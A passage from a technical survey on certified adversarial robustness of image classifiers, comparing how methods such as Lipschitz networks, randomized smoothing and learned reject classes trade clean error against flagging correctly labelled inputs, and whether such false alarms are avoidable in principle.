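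Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that combines the ordinary classification loss with a term, weighted by λ, that favours certifying whichever class the network predicts. That suits a benchmark that counts images both correct and certified, but it may be a drawback for a detector. On a misclassified image, the added term favours certifying the wrong label, which would remove a useful flag.

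The power method, the usual way to estimate K, approaches each layer's true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small. Brau and colleagues point out that this inflates the certified radius, so the system will flag too few inputs. A method that approaches the value from above avoids the problem.

Many newer networks fix the Lipschitz constant at 1 by design, which leaves only the margins to train. One common loss subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so a narrow win counts as an error. The offset is typically √2·ε, the margin that a certificate requires. The loss also divides the scores by a temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more. Another loss, EMMA, sets the offset according to the closest rival class, and the loss for a network called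 BRONet gives less weight to images that already have a large margin.

### Noise and sample size in randomized smoothing

For a smoothed classifier, the main training choice is the noise level σ. The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies on which the base classifier gives the same answer, so a check at radius r succeeds only if p is at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 1, that minimum is 99.997% at σ = 0.25, 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 84.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the required share but hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

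In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported the best σ for each of four ℓ2 radii on ImageNet. The last column is again the difference between the two columns before it, in percentages.

| Radius | Best σ | Clean error | Robust error bound | Flagged but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33 | 51 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43 | 63 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 43 | 81 | 38 |
| 3 | 1 | 56 | 88 | 32 |

The share of inputs that are classified correctly but still flagged falls by 6 points from radius 2 to radius 3, even though the check becomes stricter. The extra noise raises the error rate on clean inputs by 13 points, which leaves fewer correct answers to flag.

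A smoothed classifier can withhold an answer for two reasons. It may have too few samples to tell which class is the most frequent, or it may have a clear answer whose certified radius is below r. Consider three images with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, where the check requires a share of 84.1%:

- The base classifier says "cat" on 51% of noisy copies of the first image. Establishing that "cat" is the majority answer takes tens of thousands of copies. The radius would then be only about 0.01, so the system would still flag the image.
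- The second image gets "cat" on 75% of copies. A hundred copies are usually enough to establish the label, but the radius is 0.34 and no number of copies will make it pass.
- The third image gets "cat" on 86%, for a true radius of 0.54. With 1,000 copies, the lower confidence limit on the share is typically about 82%, so the check fails. With 10,000 it is about 85%, and the check succeeds.

More computation removes only the third flag. To remove the others, the designer would have to retrain the base classifier, change the noise or accept a smaller check radius.

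The number of samples also limits the radius any image can reach. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit on the share is at most 99.993%, even if all the copies agree. The largest possible radius is then 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so a check at radius 1 would flag every image at that noise level, however robust the classifier is.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note that researchers usually test smoothing on 1% of ImageNet's validation images to save time. That is 500 images, so a flagged-but-correct rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

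### Current results

The next table gives ℓ∞ results for the strongest methods in Melis and colleagues' comparison, with IBP as a baseline. The IBP and MTL-IBP figures come from Mao and colleagues' benchmark. CC-DIST also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but copies the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. All figures are percentages.

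| Images and radius | Method | Clean error | Robust error bound | Flagged but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 32.51 | 44.01 | 11.50 |
| | MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 35.59 | 14.41 |
| | CC-DIST | 18.45 | 35.40 | 16.95 |
| | AD-CERT | 20.79 | 34.92 | 14.13 |
| | SortNet | 32.28 | 43.06 | 10.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.49 | 64.72 | 13.23 |
| | MTL-IBP | 45.72 | 64.59 | 18.87 |
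| | CC-DIST | 44.87 | 64.48 | 19.61 |
| | AD-CERT | 46.31 | 64.16 | 17.85 |
| | SortNet | 45.16 | 59.61 | 14.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 73.23 | 80.18 | 6.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 64.03 | 72.27 | 8.24 |
| | CC-DIST | 56.22 | 72.12 | 15.90 |
| | AD-CERT | 59.94 | 71.81 | 11.87 |
| | SortNet | 74.31 | 81.82 | 7.51 |

For comparison, standard training of the network design used in the benchmark gives a clean error of 8.73% on CIFAR-10 and 52.04% on TinyImageNet.

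These results only loosely bound the total number of flags. For AD-CERT at 8/255, the benign flag rate could be anywhere from 17.85% to 64.16%.

On MNIST at 0.1, an easy task, the improvement since 2018 is large. Wong and Kolter's network had a clean error of 1.80% and a flagged-but-correct rate of 4.02%, while AD-CERT has rates of 0.75% and 0.72%.

For ℓ2 changes, Zhang and colleagues identify Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their design uses weight matrices that preserve distances exactly and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features. The table compares their largest network with earlier ones, in percentages.

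| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius | Network | Clean error | Robust error bound | Flagged but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet, with generated training images | 47.7 | 59.3 | 11.6 |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 43.0 | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| 1 | LiResNet | 81.2 | 85.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 59.0 | 77.6 | 18.6 |

At radius 1, even the 2019 smoothed classifier, with a clean error of 43% and a robust error bound of 63%, did better than LipNeXt. Later smoothing methods improved on it by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. But smoothing certificates take far more computation than Lipschitz ones and are only probabilistic.

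### Fewer flags at the price of more errors

LiResNet is the worst network in both tables, but it has the lowest flagged-but-correct rate in either. It mislabels 81.2% of unaltered images, so it has few correct answers to flag. LipNeXt's flagged-but-correct rate is four times as high, but it returns a correct, certified answer for 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and MTL-IBP have almost the same robust error bound, so both return correct, certified answers for about 35% of images. IBP's flagged-but-correct rate is 5.64 points lower, but its clean error is 5.77 points higher. If the extra images IBP misclassifies lack certificates, the fallback receives just as many inputs as it would with MTL-IBP. If they have certificates, the system flags fewer images but returns more wrong answers. In either case, IBP's lower rate does not make it the better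 detector.

A real improvement lowers either the clean error or the flagged-but-correct rate without raising the other. SortNet achieves this at 8/255, where its clean error is within 0.3 points of CC-DIST's and its flagged-but-correct rate is 5.2 points lower. It has no such advantage at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet, where its clean error is far higher than the best methods'.

More training data can lower both clean error and the flagged-but-correct rate. When Hu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set, the clean error of a network with 256 million parameters fell from 15.0% to 11.8%. Its flagged-but-correct rate fell from 11.8% to 9.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and from 41.7% to 33.3% at 108/255. Each added image helps less as the data set grows, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added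 about 5% to certified accuracy.

Some rankings also depend on the verifier. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the retrained CC-DIST flagged 21.24% of images despite labelling them correctly, against 14.01% for AD-CERT. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 11% of images on both networks. Almost all of the difference came from images that were neither verified nor successfully attacked, which made up 10.17% for CC-DIST and 3.18% for AD-CERT. With a stronger verifier, CC-DIST could match or beat AD-CERT. CC-DIST's original developers reported a lower rate of 16.95%, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

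Changing the training method makes little difference for some inputs. Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six certified methods and counted, for each of the 10,000 test digits, how many networks labelled it correctly and certified it. At a radius of 0.3, all six networks failed on the same 452 digits, which made up more than 70% of each network's failures. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been zero. Mao and colleagues suggest that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others.

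### Training for a different radius from the check

The training radius can differ from the check radius. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each at many radii. Their best network for a check at 0.1 was one trained at 0.2, with a clean error of 1.06% and a flagged-but-correct rate of 1.17%. For a check at 0.2, the best was one trained at 0.4. This is probably because training at exactly the check radius leaves many inputs only just certifiable, so small differences between training and test images push some below the threshold.

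A wide safety margin reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. AD-CERT's clean error on CIFAR-10 is 20.79% when trained for 2/255 and 46.31% when trained for 8/255. Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius for ImageNet to 1.5 times the test radius, and they trained separate networks for 36/255 and 1 because the two radii are far apart. The network for the larger radius had a clean error 16 points higher.

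The flag rate can rise steeply if the check radius is larger than the one the designer trained for. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt, their 256-million-parameter network trained without generated images, with AOL, an older network whose training favours large radii. Clean error is 15.0% for LipNeXt and 28.4% for AOL.

| ℓ2 check radius | LipNeXt, correct and certified | LipNeXt, flagged but correct | AOL, correct and certified | AOL, flagged but correct |
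|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 73.2% | 11.8% | 64.0% | 7.6% |
| 72/255 | 58.8% | 26.2% | 56.4% | 15.2% |
| 108/255 | 43.3% | 41.7% | 49.0% | 22.6% |

For a check at 36/255, LipNeXt gives more correct, certified answers than AOL, which has a lower flag rate but nearly twice the clean error. At 108/255, AOL gives more correct, certified answers and flags about half as many correct answers as LipNeXt does. A designer who expects attacks of that size might prefer AOL, despite its higher clean error.

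## Whether false alarms can be avoided in principle

Better training and stronger verifiers lower the flag rate, but every certified classifier in the tables above still flags some inputs it labels correctly. Whether any classifier could avoid this depends on how far apart benign inputs of different classes lie. The question matters only for accurate classifiers, because a classifier that gives every input the same label never needs to flag anything.

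### The gap that the data must have

Any classifier that uses two labels has some inputs next to a boundary, and a sound check must flag them. For a similar reason, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call efforts to certify robustness futile. They assume that every combination of input values counts, and they treat inputs drawn from a particular distribution as a separate case. False alarms fall under that separate case because they involve benign inputs. The points where the label changes may be images that nobody would submit, such as a cat half faded into a dog. A perfect verifier raises no false alarms if no benign input lies within r of a boundary.

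Leino and colleagues prove how large a gap this requires. If a system accepts two inputs at check radius r and gives them different labels, the inputs are more than 2r apart. The proof uses the midpoint argument behind the half check. If the inputs were at most 2r apart, their midpoint would lie within r of both and would need both labels.

A system can label every benign input correctly and flag none of them only if any two benign inputs from different classes are more than 2r apart. For an attack budget ε, the full check (r = ε) needs a gap of more than 2ε, while the half check (r = ε/2), which has a weaker guarantee, needs more than ε. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are closer than the required gap, the system must flag or mislabel at least one of them.

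*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that a sufficient gap between classes also makes a perfect system possible. Its classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible benign member of each class and chooses the closest class. A benign cat is at distance 0 from the cats and more than 2r from the dogs. Moving it by r raises the first distance to at most r and leaves the second above r, so the label cannot change. The distance to a fixed set never changes by more than the input moves, so a simple Lipschitz check can certify the label of every benign input, and loose bounds cause no false alarms. But building this classifier requires knowing where every benign input could lie.

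Training may also place the boundary too close to one class, even when the gap between classes is wide enough to avoid false alarms. Izza and Marques-Silva trained a linear classifier on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The classes are 0.3 apart, so with a boundary at 0.55, a check with any radius below 0.15 would flag none of the five numbers. Standard software put the boundary at about 0.695. That classifier labels all five correctly, but a check with radius 0.1 would flag 0.7.

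### Gaps measured in image collections

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels in four collections, including Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The last column of the table gives half the smaller gap, and a check radius must be below that value to meet the condition.

| Images | Usual ε | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap between test and training images | Limit on r |
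|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In all four datasets, examples with different labels are far enough apart that the full check at the usual budget need not cause false alarms. Yang and colleagues first removed a few bad examples. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images appeared both as a cat and as a dog. No system can accept both copies of such an image and label both correctly, whatever its check radius.

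These gaps show that some classifier handles the sampled images perfectly, but not that anyone could learn a classifier that does as well on new images. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so a gap of 0.212 means that at least one of the 3,072 values differs by at least 54 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Two unrelated photographs will usually differ by that much whatever they show. Yang and colleagues also repeated the measurement after assigning labels at random. On CIFAR-10 the smallest gaps were still 0.125 and 0.098, and a full check needs only 0.062. MNIST with random labels also met the condition. The nearest-class rule could therefore fit random labels on these images without flagging any of them, even though no classifier can predict the random label of a new image.

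Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples and that the underlying classes may be closer together than the samples are. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. To show that ordinary networks can represent a suitable classifier, they trained some on the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled every test image correctly and withstood their attack on 99.99% of them, but they did not certify its robustness.

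Networks without access to the test images did far worse. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is generalisation, meaning performance on images outside the training set. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the difference between training and test results for most methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses the amount of training data.

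### Overlapping classes and uncertain labels

The opposing argument is that real classes overlap. A blurred photograph of an animal from behind might show a cat or a dog, and no classifier can always label it correctly. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach on a given distribution. It was 2.28% in the earlier example with cats and dogs on a line. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the Bayes error also limits certified accuracy. Requiring robustness extends each input's label to its neighbourhood, so they blur each class's distribution by the check radius. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. In one artificial two-class data set, blurring raised it from 5.39% to 9.66%.

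They next prove that the share of inputs on which no classifier can be robust is at least the share with uncertain labels. The theorem uses a strict definition of robustness, under which a prediction must match every label that an input or its neighbours could have. Suppose benign inputs form two widely separated groups, cats and dogs, but annotators have swapped 5% of the labels at random. Every label is then uncertain, so by this definition no classifier is robust anywhere. But a classifier with its boundary in the empty space between the groups would certify every input, flag none and agree with 95% of the labels. The uncertain labels cause errors but not false alarms, which require benign inputs near the boundary.

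Zhang and Sun use a separate formula for certified accuracy as papers usually measure it. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the formula gives a limit of 67.49%. The best published result in 2023 was 62.84%, and AD-CERT has since reached 65.08%, so these figures would leave little room for improvement.

However, the formula can give a limit that is too low. Suppose that cats are spread evenly between 1 and 2 on a line, and dogs between −2 and −1. A classifier with its boundary at 0 labels every input correctly, and a perfect verifier certifies every input at a radius of 0.9. The formula still gives an unavoidable error of 13.6%, because it counts errors on the blurred distribution, whose inputs reach closer to the boundary than any real input. The CIFAR-10 limit also appears to be too low. The adversarially trained network in Melis and colleagues' study withstood AutoAttack on 72.41%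 of test images at the same radius. Unless AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 5% of the images, that network is more robust than the supposed limit allows.

The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on kernel density estimation, which approximates a distribution by placing a small blob of probability around each known image. In thousands of dimensions, the width of these blobs strongly affects the estimated overlap.

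Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real image classes are well separated. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images. This disagreement shows that some labels are uncertain, but not that images of different classes lie within 2r of each other in pixel values, which the lemma requires for flags or errors to be unavoidable. The Bayes errors that Zhang and Sun report for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also small, between 3.1% and 5.2%.

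### A trade-off for every rejected region

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, consider a two-class classifier that has fixed boundaries and can reject inputs. Its nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that it misclassifies or rejects. Its adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it misclassifies without rejecting them. They prove that enlarging the rejected region raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

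The proof considers only the newly rejected inputs. Rejecting them changes what counts as an error in only two ways. Unaltered inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly now count as nominal errors, and altered inputs that it had misclassified no longer count as adversarial errors.

In the example with normally distributed cats and dogs, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 who always makes the most damaging change produces these errors:

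| Check radius | Nominal error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| no check | 2.28% | 15.87% |
| 0.25 | 6.68% | 6.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.87% | 2.28% |

The 2.28% that remains in the last row consists of inputs that the classifier would misread without any attack.

The theorem compares a rejection region only with a larger one that contains it. When neither region contains the other, one can have both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. For example, rejecting everything between 1 and 1.5 on the line would flag far more cats than rejecting a band around the boundary, and would stop few attacks. Moving the region can therefore reduce both errors. Retraining the classifier can also reduce both, since the theorem applies only when the decision boundaries are fixed.

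The theorem also requires some benign inputs in the added region, because otherwise the nominal error stays the same. In the example with cats between 1 and 2 and dogs between −2 and −1, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 can make an unchecked classifier mislabel half of all inputs. A check at 0.75 stops all of these attacks and flags no benign input. The theorem does not settle whether false alarms can be avoided, because that again depends on whether the data leave a gap between the classes.

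To resist some attackers, a classifier must be able to reject inputs, even if the gap between classes is wide. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an input any distance, but only in a random direction, through the space of features that a network computes. The paper proves that if a classifier must always answer, the attacker succeeds nearly half the time on almost all inputs of at least one class. A classifier that answers only when a training example is close by can resist the attack if the classes are well separated and the feature space has many dimensions. Requiring the training example to be closer makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the classifier then rejects more benign inputs.

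### The case against a fundamental conflict

Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and easy certification may be compatible. Many papers cite a 2019 example by Tsipras and colleagues as proof that accuracy and robustness conflict. In the example, one feature gives the correct label most of the time, and many weaker features have slightly different averages for the two classes. An attacker who can shift every feature by the difference between the averages can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, so a classifier that relies on them for high accuracy fails under attack. Mangal and colleagues object that the two classes overlap, so nearly identical inputs can have different true labels. They consider this a poor model for robustness, which assumes that a small change to an input doesn't change its true label.

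They argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the classes are at least 2ε apart, and they cite measurements by Yang and colleagues as evidence that real data meet this condition. They concede that a trade-off is unavoidable without it.

Mangal and colleagues also address false alarms caused by loose bounds. An incomplete verifier can't certify every robust classifier, but a designer needs only one classifier that is robust and easy to certify. They cite a 2023 proof by Leino that such a classifier exists for any distribution with the required gap. Its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the distance to the boundary, so a simple check of that ratio certifies every input that is far enough from the boundary. Leino and colleagues had proved a related result in 2021. If a classifier's local Lipschitz bounds, computed separately around each input, certify a finite set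 of inputs, then there is another classifier that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with a single global bound.

Neither proof shows how to train the classifier. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary piecewise-linear network needs more capacity to approximate Leino's ideal function than to represent a boundary that is robust but hard to certify. Their argument is therefore about which classifiers can exist, while the certified accuracies in the previous section measure what current training achieves.

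### Inputs that leave no gap

Two papers from late 2026 study distributions in which benign inputs occur on both sides of the boundary and right up to it. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse what they call the boundary susceptibility probability. This is the probability that a benign input lies within r of one with a different predicted label, which is exactly the benign flag rate of a perfect verifier. They prove that

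½(E + B) ≤ A ≤ E + B.

Here B is this flag rate, E is how far the classifier's clean error exceeds the Bayes error, and A is how far its error under attack exceeds the Bayes error. In the example with normal distributions, E is zero and B is 15.73% at a radius of 0.5. A is 15.87% − 2.28% = 13.59%, which is within the limits.

They assume that inputs fill the whole space, with a density that never falls below some positive level. A classifier can then lower B only by removing boundaries, which may raise E. Suppose that dogs are slightly more common than cats in a narrow strip, and cats are more common everywhere around it. Giving the strip its own label creates boundaries, and the flags around them raise B by an amount proportional to r. Labelling the strip "cat" removes those flags but misclassifies most of its inputs. If the probability of "dog" changes steadily across the strip's edges,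 the extra error is roughly proportional to the square of the strip's width. Ignoring constants, a classifier facing attacks of size 0.01 should therefore label strips narrower than about 0.1 "cat" and keep the "dog" label on wider ones.

For the hardest distributions of this kind, some penalty remains even if the designer knows the distribution exactly. How it grows with the radius r depends on β, which measures how smoothly the probability of each label varies in its least smooth direction, and α, which is larger when fewer inputs have labels close to an even chance. The penalty grows in proportion to r if αβ is above 1, and to r raised to the power β(1 + α)/(β + 1) if αβ is below 1. With β = 1 and α = ½, the power is ¾, so a radius ten times smaller reduces the penalty by a factor of only about 5.6.

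Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more optimistic result about a different quantity, the distance between the boundary that is best under attack and the one with the lowest clean error. If the classifier can take any shape, this distance is at most proportional to ε where the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε where it may have corners. Robustness to small attacks therefore requires only a small shift of the boundary. But a boundary in the right place can still cause many flags, as in the example with normal distributions, where the best boundary stays at 0. Morris and colleagues also assume that the data have positive density everywhere, so some flags are unavoidable in their setting too.

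Images probably don't fill the input space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers also haven't proven that a clean gap exists between all the photographs a system might receive, because they have measured gaps only in finite collections. Even a favourable distribution might be hard to learn from examples. The finite-sample guarantee of Morris and colleagues requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of input values. For MNIST images and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹⁷⁶ examples, though fewer may be enough in practice.

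## Guarantees that flag fewer benign inputs

The full check accepts an input only if a verifier proves that every input within ε of it has the same label. A designer can lower the flag rate by weakening the guarantee. The half check does this by giving up protection for original inputs that the system would have flagged. Other designs let the network learn what to reject, certify only one class, or ignore confusion between similar labels. Some systems pass flagged inputs to a second certified model, which breaks the guarantee even though it appears to preserve it.

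### A learned reject class

In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) add a reject class to a classifier and train it along with the ordinary classes. The system flags an input if the reject class has the highest score. The network learns this score from data, whereas a GloRo network computes its reject score from a certificate.

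The certified property concerns a test input whose true label is known. At every point within ε of it, the network must either give the true label or reject. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write this as a condition on every wrong class k:

min over all allowed changes of max(s_y − s_k, s_a − s_k) ≥ 0,

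where s stands for the scores, y for the true class and a for the reject class. An ordinary certificate requires the true class to win everywhere.

Suppose the cat and dog classifier on the number line learns to reject everything between −0.25 and 0.25, and ε is 0.5. It labels a cat at 0.3 correctly. An attacker can move this cat as far as −0.2, but the network rejects it there, so the cat meets the condition. The full check would flag the same cat unaltered, because some inputs within 0.5 of it have the label "dog". With a learned reject class, the system runs no verifier on live inputs and flags a benign input only if the network rejects it.

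A verifier can prove the property even when neither the true class nor the reject class wins everywhere. Suppose a hidden unit h can take any value from 0 to 1 within the budget, "cat" beats "dog" by 0.6 − h, and "reject" beats "dog" by h − 0.4. Each margin can fall to −0.4, but their average is always 0.1. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so "dog" never wins. Baharlouei and colleagues search for the weighted average of the margins that gives the highest lower limit. Any nonnegative weights that add up to one give a valid limit.

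The training loss has three parts:

L_robust + λ₁·L_reject + λ₂·L_clean.

L_clean is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, and it discourages the network from rejecting them. L_robust is the worst-case loss from the previous sections, which always uses the true label as the target. L_reject is also a worst-case loss, but for each altered image its target is either the true label or "reject", whichever gives the smaller loss. If an altered cat has scores of 1.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 2.0 for reject, the loss is 1.46 with "cat" as the target and 0.46 with "reject", so L_reject uses 0.46. Training replaces both worst-case losses with upper bounds from interval arithmetic.

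Baharlouei and colleagues use several reject classes because a single one may not cover attacks on different sides of the benign data. In their one-dimensional example, benign inputs cluster around 0 and attacks around −10 and 10. A single linear reject score can cut off only one side, which leaves an error of about 34%, while two scores cut off both sides and bring the error below 1%. An extra layer could merge several reject classes into one, but interval bounds loosen with every layer.

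Adding reject classes does not always help. Training with ten reject classes left several of them nearly identical, and a small CIFAR-10 network did worse with ten than with one. Penalizing reject classes that contribute too little to the proofs fixed this.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Baharlouei and colleagues, in percentages. "Clean error" includes unaltered images that the network rejects. "Unproven" is the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove the relevant property. For IBP, that property is an ordinary certificate on the true label.

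| ε | Network | Clean error | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | IBP, no reject class | 50.51 | 68.44 |
| | One reject class | 55.60 | 63.63 |
| | Several, interval bounds | 56.72 | 61.45 |
| | Several, β-CROWN | 56.72 | 57.55 |
| 16/255 | IBP, no reject class | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| | One reject class | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| | Several, interval bounds | 66.25 | 64.57 |
| | Several, β-CROWN | 66.25 | 62.81 |

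At 8/255, the IBP network with a full check returns a correct answer for 31.56% of unaltered images, and the network with one reject class does so for 44.40%. But the proof for the reject-class network covers only 36.37% of images, so at least 8.03% get a correct answer without proof that an attacker cannot turn them into accepted errors. The full check rules out such attacks for every correctly labelled image.

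An accepted input also has no certificate of its own. The proof starts from an original with a known label, but the live system receives only an input that someone may already have altered. A designer could run the same verifier on live inputs, using the predicted label in place of the true one. If everything within ε of an input gets that label or is rejected, then there is no original within ε that the system would have accepted under another label. This restores a guarantee for accepted originals, but it also brings back flags caused by loose bounds. At ε = 8/255, the network with one reject class would then return correct answers for at most 36.37% of images.

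At 16/255, the networks with several reject classes have a lower unproven share than clean error, which is possible because rejecting the unaltered image counts as a success. With interval bounds, at least 1.68% of the images are proven "robust" even though the network rejects them before any attack. The unproven share is therefore hard to interpret without the clean error.

The β-CROWN result at 8/255 is doubtful, although some improvement over interval bounds is normal because β-CROWN splits the problem into cases. Baharlouei and colleagues also report that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of images at the same radius, against a network with almost the same clean error (56.44%). On the same network, an attack cannot succeed on more images than a sound verifier leaves unproven. Either the two networks differ more than their clean errors suggest, or one of the figures is wrong.

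All of these results also assign no penalty to rejecting an altered image. *Playing it Safe* (2019), an early study of the approach, defends this choice by arguing that a car unsure about an object can avoid it, stop or ask a human to take over, and that any of these is better than acting on a wrong answer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) objects that rejection can have serious consequences in practice, for example in a self-driving system that reads traffic signs.

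### The same protection from a half check

Tramèr compared the 2021 detector with a certified classifier from 2020 that has no reject class. A classifier robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε, so a fair comparison evaluates the classifier at half the detector's radius.

| Detection radius | Detector, certified accuracy | Classifier at half the radius, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
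| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The learned reject class therefore gave slightly less protection than a half check on an existing classifier could have. The first gap may be a little wider than the table shows, because Sheikholeslami and colleagues report an error of 63.63%, which leaves 36.37%, not 37%.

Tramèr considers such a match weaker evidence for certified systems than for uncertified ones. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every point in the neighbourhood, so it would not be very surprising if a slow certified classifier far outperformed the detectors. In 2021, the learned detector had the practical advantage of efficiency.

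Later results have not clearly changed the comparison. With several reject classes and interval bounds, the proven share at 8/255 is 38.55%, close to the classifier's 39%. At 16/255 it is 35.43%, but Tramèr counts an image only if the detector also labels the unaltered version correctly, so the share that counts cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 33.75%. Classifiers have since improved. SortNet, the Lipschitz network in the earlier table, gives correct, certified answers at 8/255 for 40.39% of images, and a half check on it would protect all of those images against changes of up to 16/255.

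### Certificates for one class

Some attackers gain from only one kind of error. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) designed a two-class network that certifies only one class, the "sensitive class", which in a spam filter is spam.

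The network computes a score g(φ(x)) and labels the message "spam" if the score is positive. The function φ is a simple transformation that stretches distances by at most a known factor L. The function g is convex, so its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The network achieves this by using ReLUs and allowing no negative weights on the outputs of earlier layers. The certified radius of a message labelled "spam" is

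r = g(φ(x)) ÷ (L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖),

where ∇g is the slope of g at that point. The length of the slope depends on the norm of the attack budget, and for ℓ∞ changes it is the sum of the absolute values. A change of size d moves φ(x) by at most L·d, so the tangent falls by at most L·d·‖∇g‖. The score cannot fall below the tangent, so it stays positive for every change smaller than r. The calculation takes one run of the network and one gradient.

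Suppose φ leaves its input unchanged and g(x) = x² − 1, so inputs below −1 or above 1 are spam. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives a certified radius of about 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. At x = 0, the label is "not spam", and the method gives no certificate because the tangent sets no upper limit on how fast the score can rise.

This makes detection at run time difficult, because altered spam that has fooled the filter is labelled "not spam". A message labelled "spam" needs no flag, since no attacker wants that label. Any message labelled "not spam" could be altered spam, and ruling this out would require a certificate that everything within ε of it is also "not spam", but the network certifies the label "spam" instead. Its certificates are useful offline, where they prove that no change within the budget could get a given test message past the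 filter.

To screen live messages, a designer could make "not spam" the certified class instead of "spam", or use a verifier that covers both classes. The system would then accept every "spam" label and flag each "not spam" label that lacks a certificate at ε. This one-sided check catches every change within the budget that turns a "spam" label into "not spam".

The number of flags the one-sided check avoids depends on the mix of messages. In the earlier example with normal distributions, if the cats stand for spam and the dogs for ordinary mail, the full check at r = 0.5 flags 15.73% of messages, while the one-sided check flags only the 7.87% between −0.5 and 0. If 90% of messages are ordinary mail and the boundary stays at 0, the full check still flags 15.73%, but the one-sided check flags 12.45% because most flags fall on ordinary mail near the boundary.

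Moving the filter's threshold can also avoid flags. With the threshold at −0.5 instead of 0, every message on the spam side of 0 keeps the label "spam" after any change of less than 0.5. The ordinary messages between −0.5 and 0, which make up 13.59% of ordinary mail, then go to the spam folder without a review. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the filter labels everything "spam", so the certified radii are infinite and accuracy on ordinary mail is zero. To compare networks fairly, they set each threshold so that both classes have the same clean accuracy.

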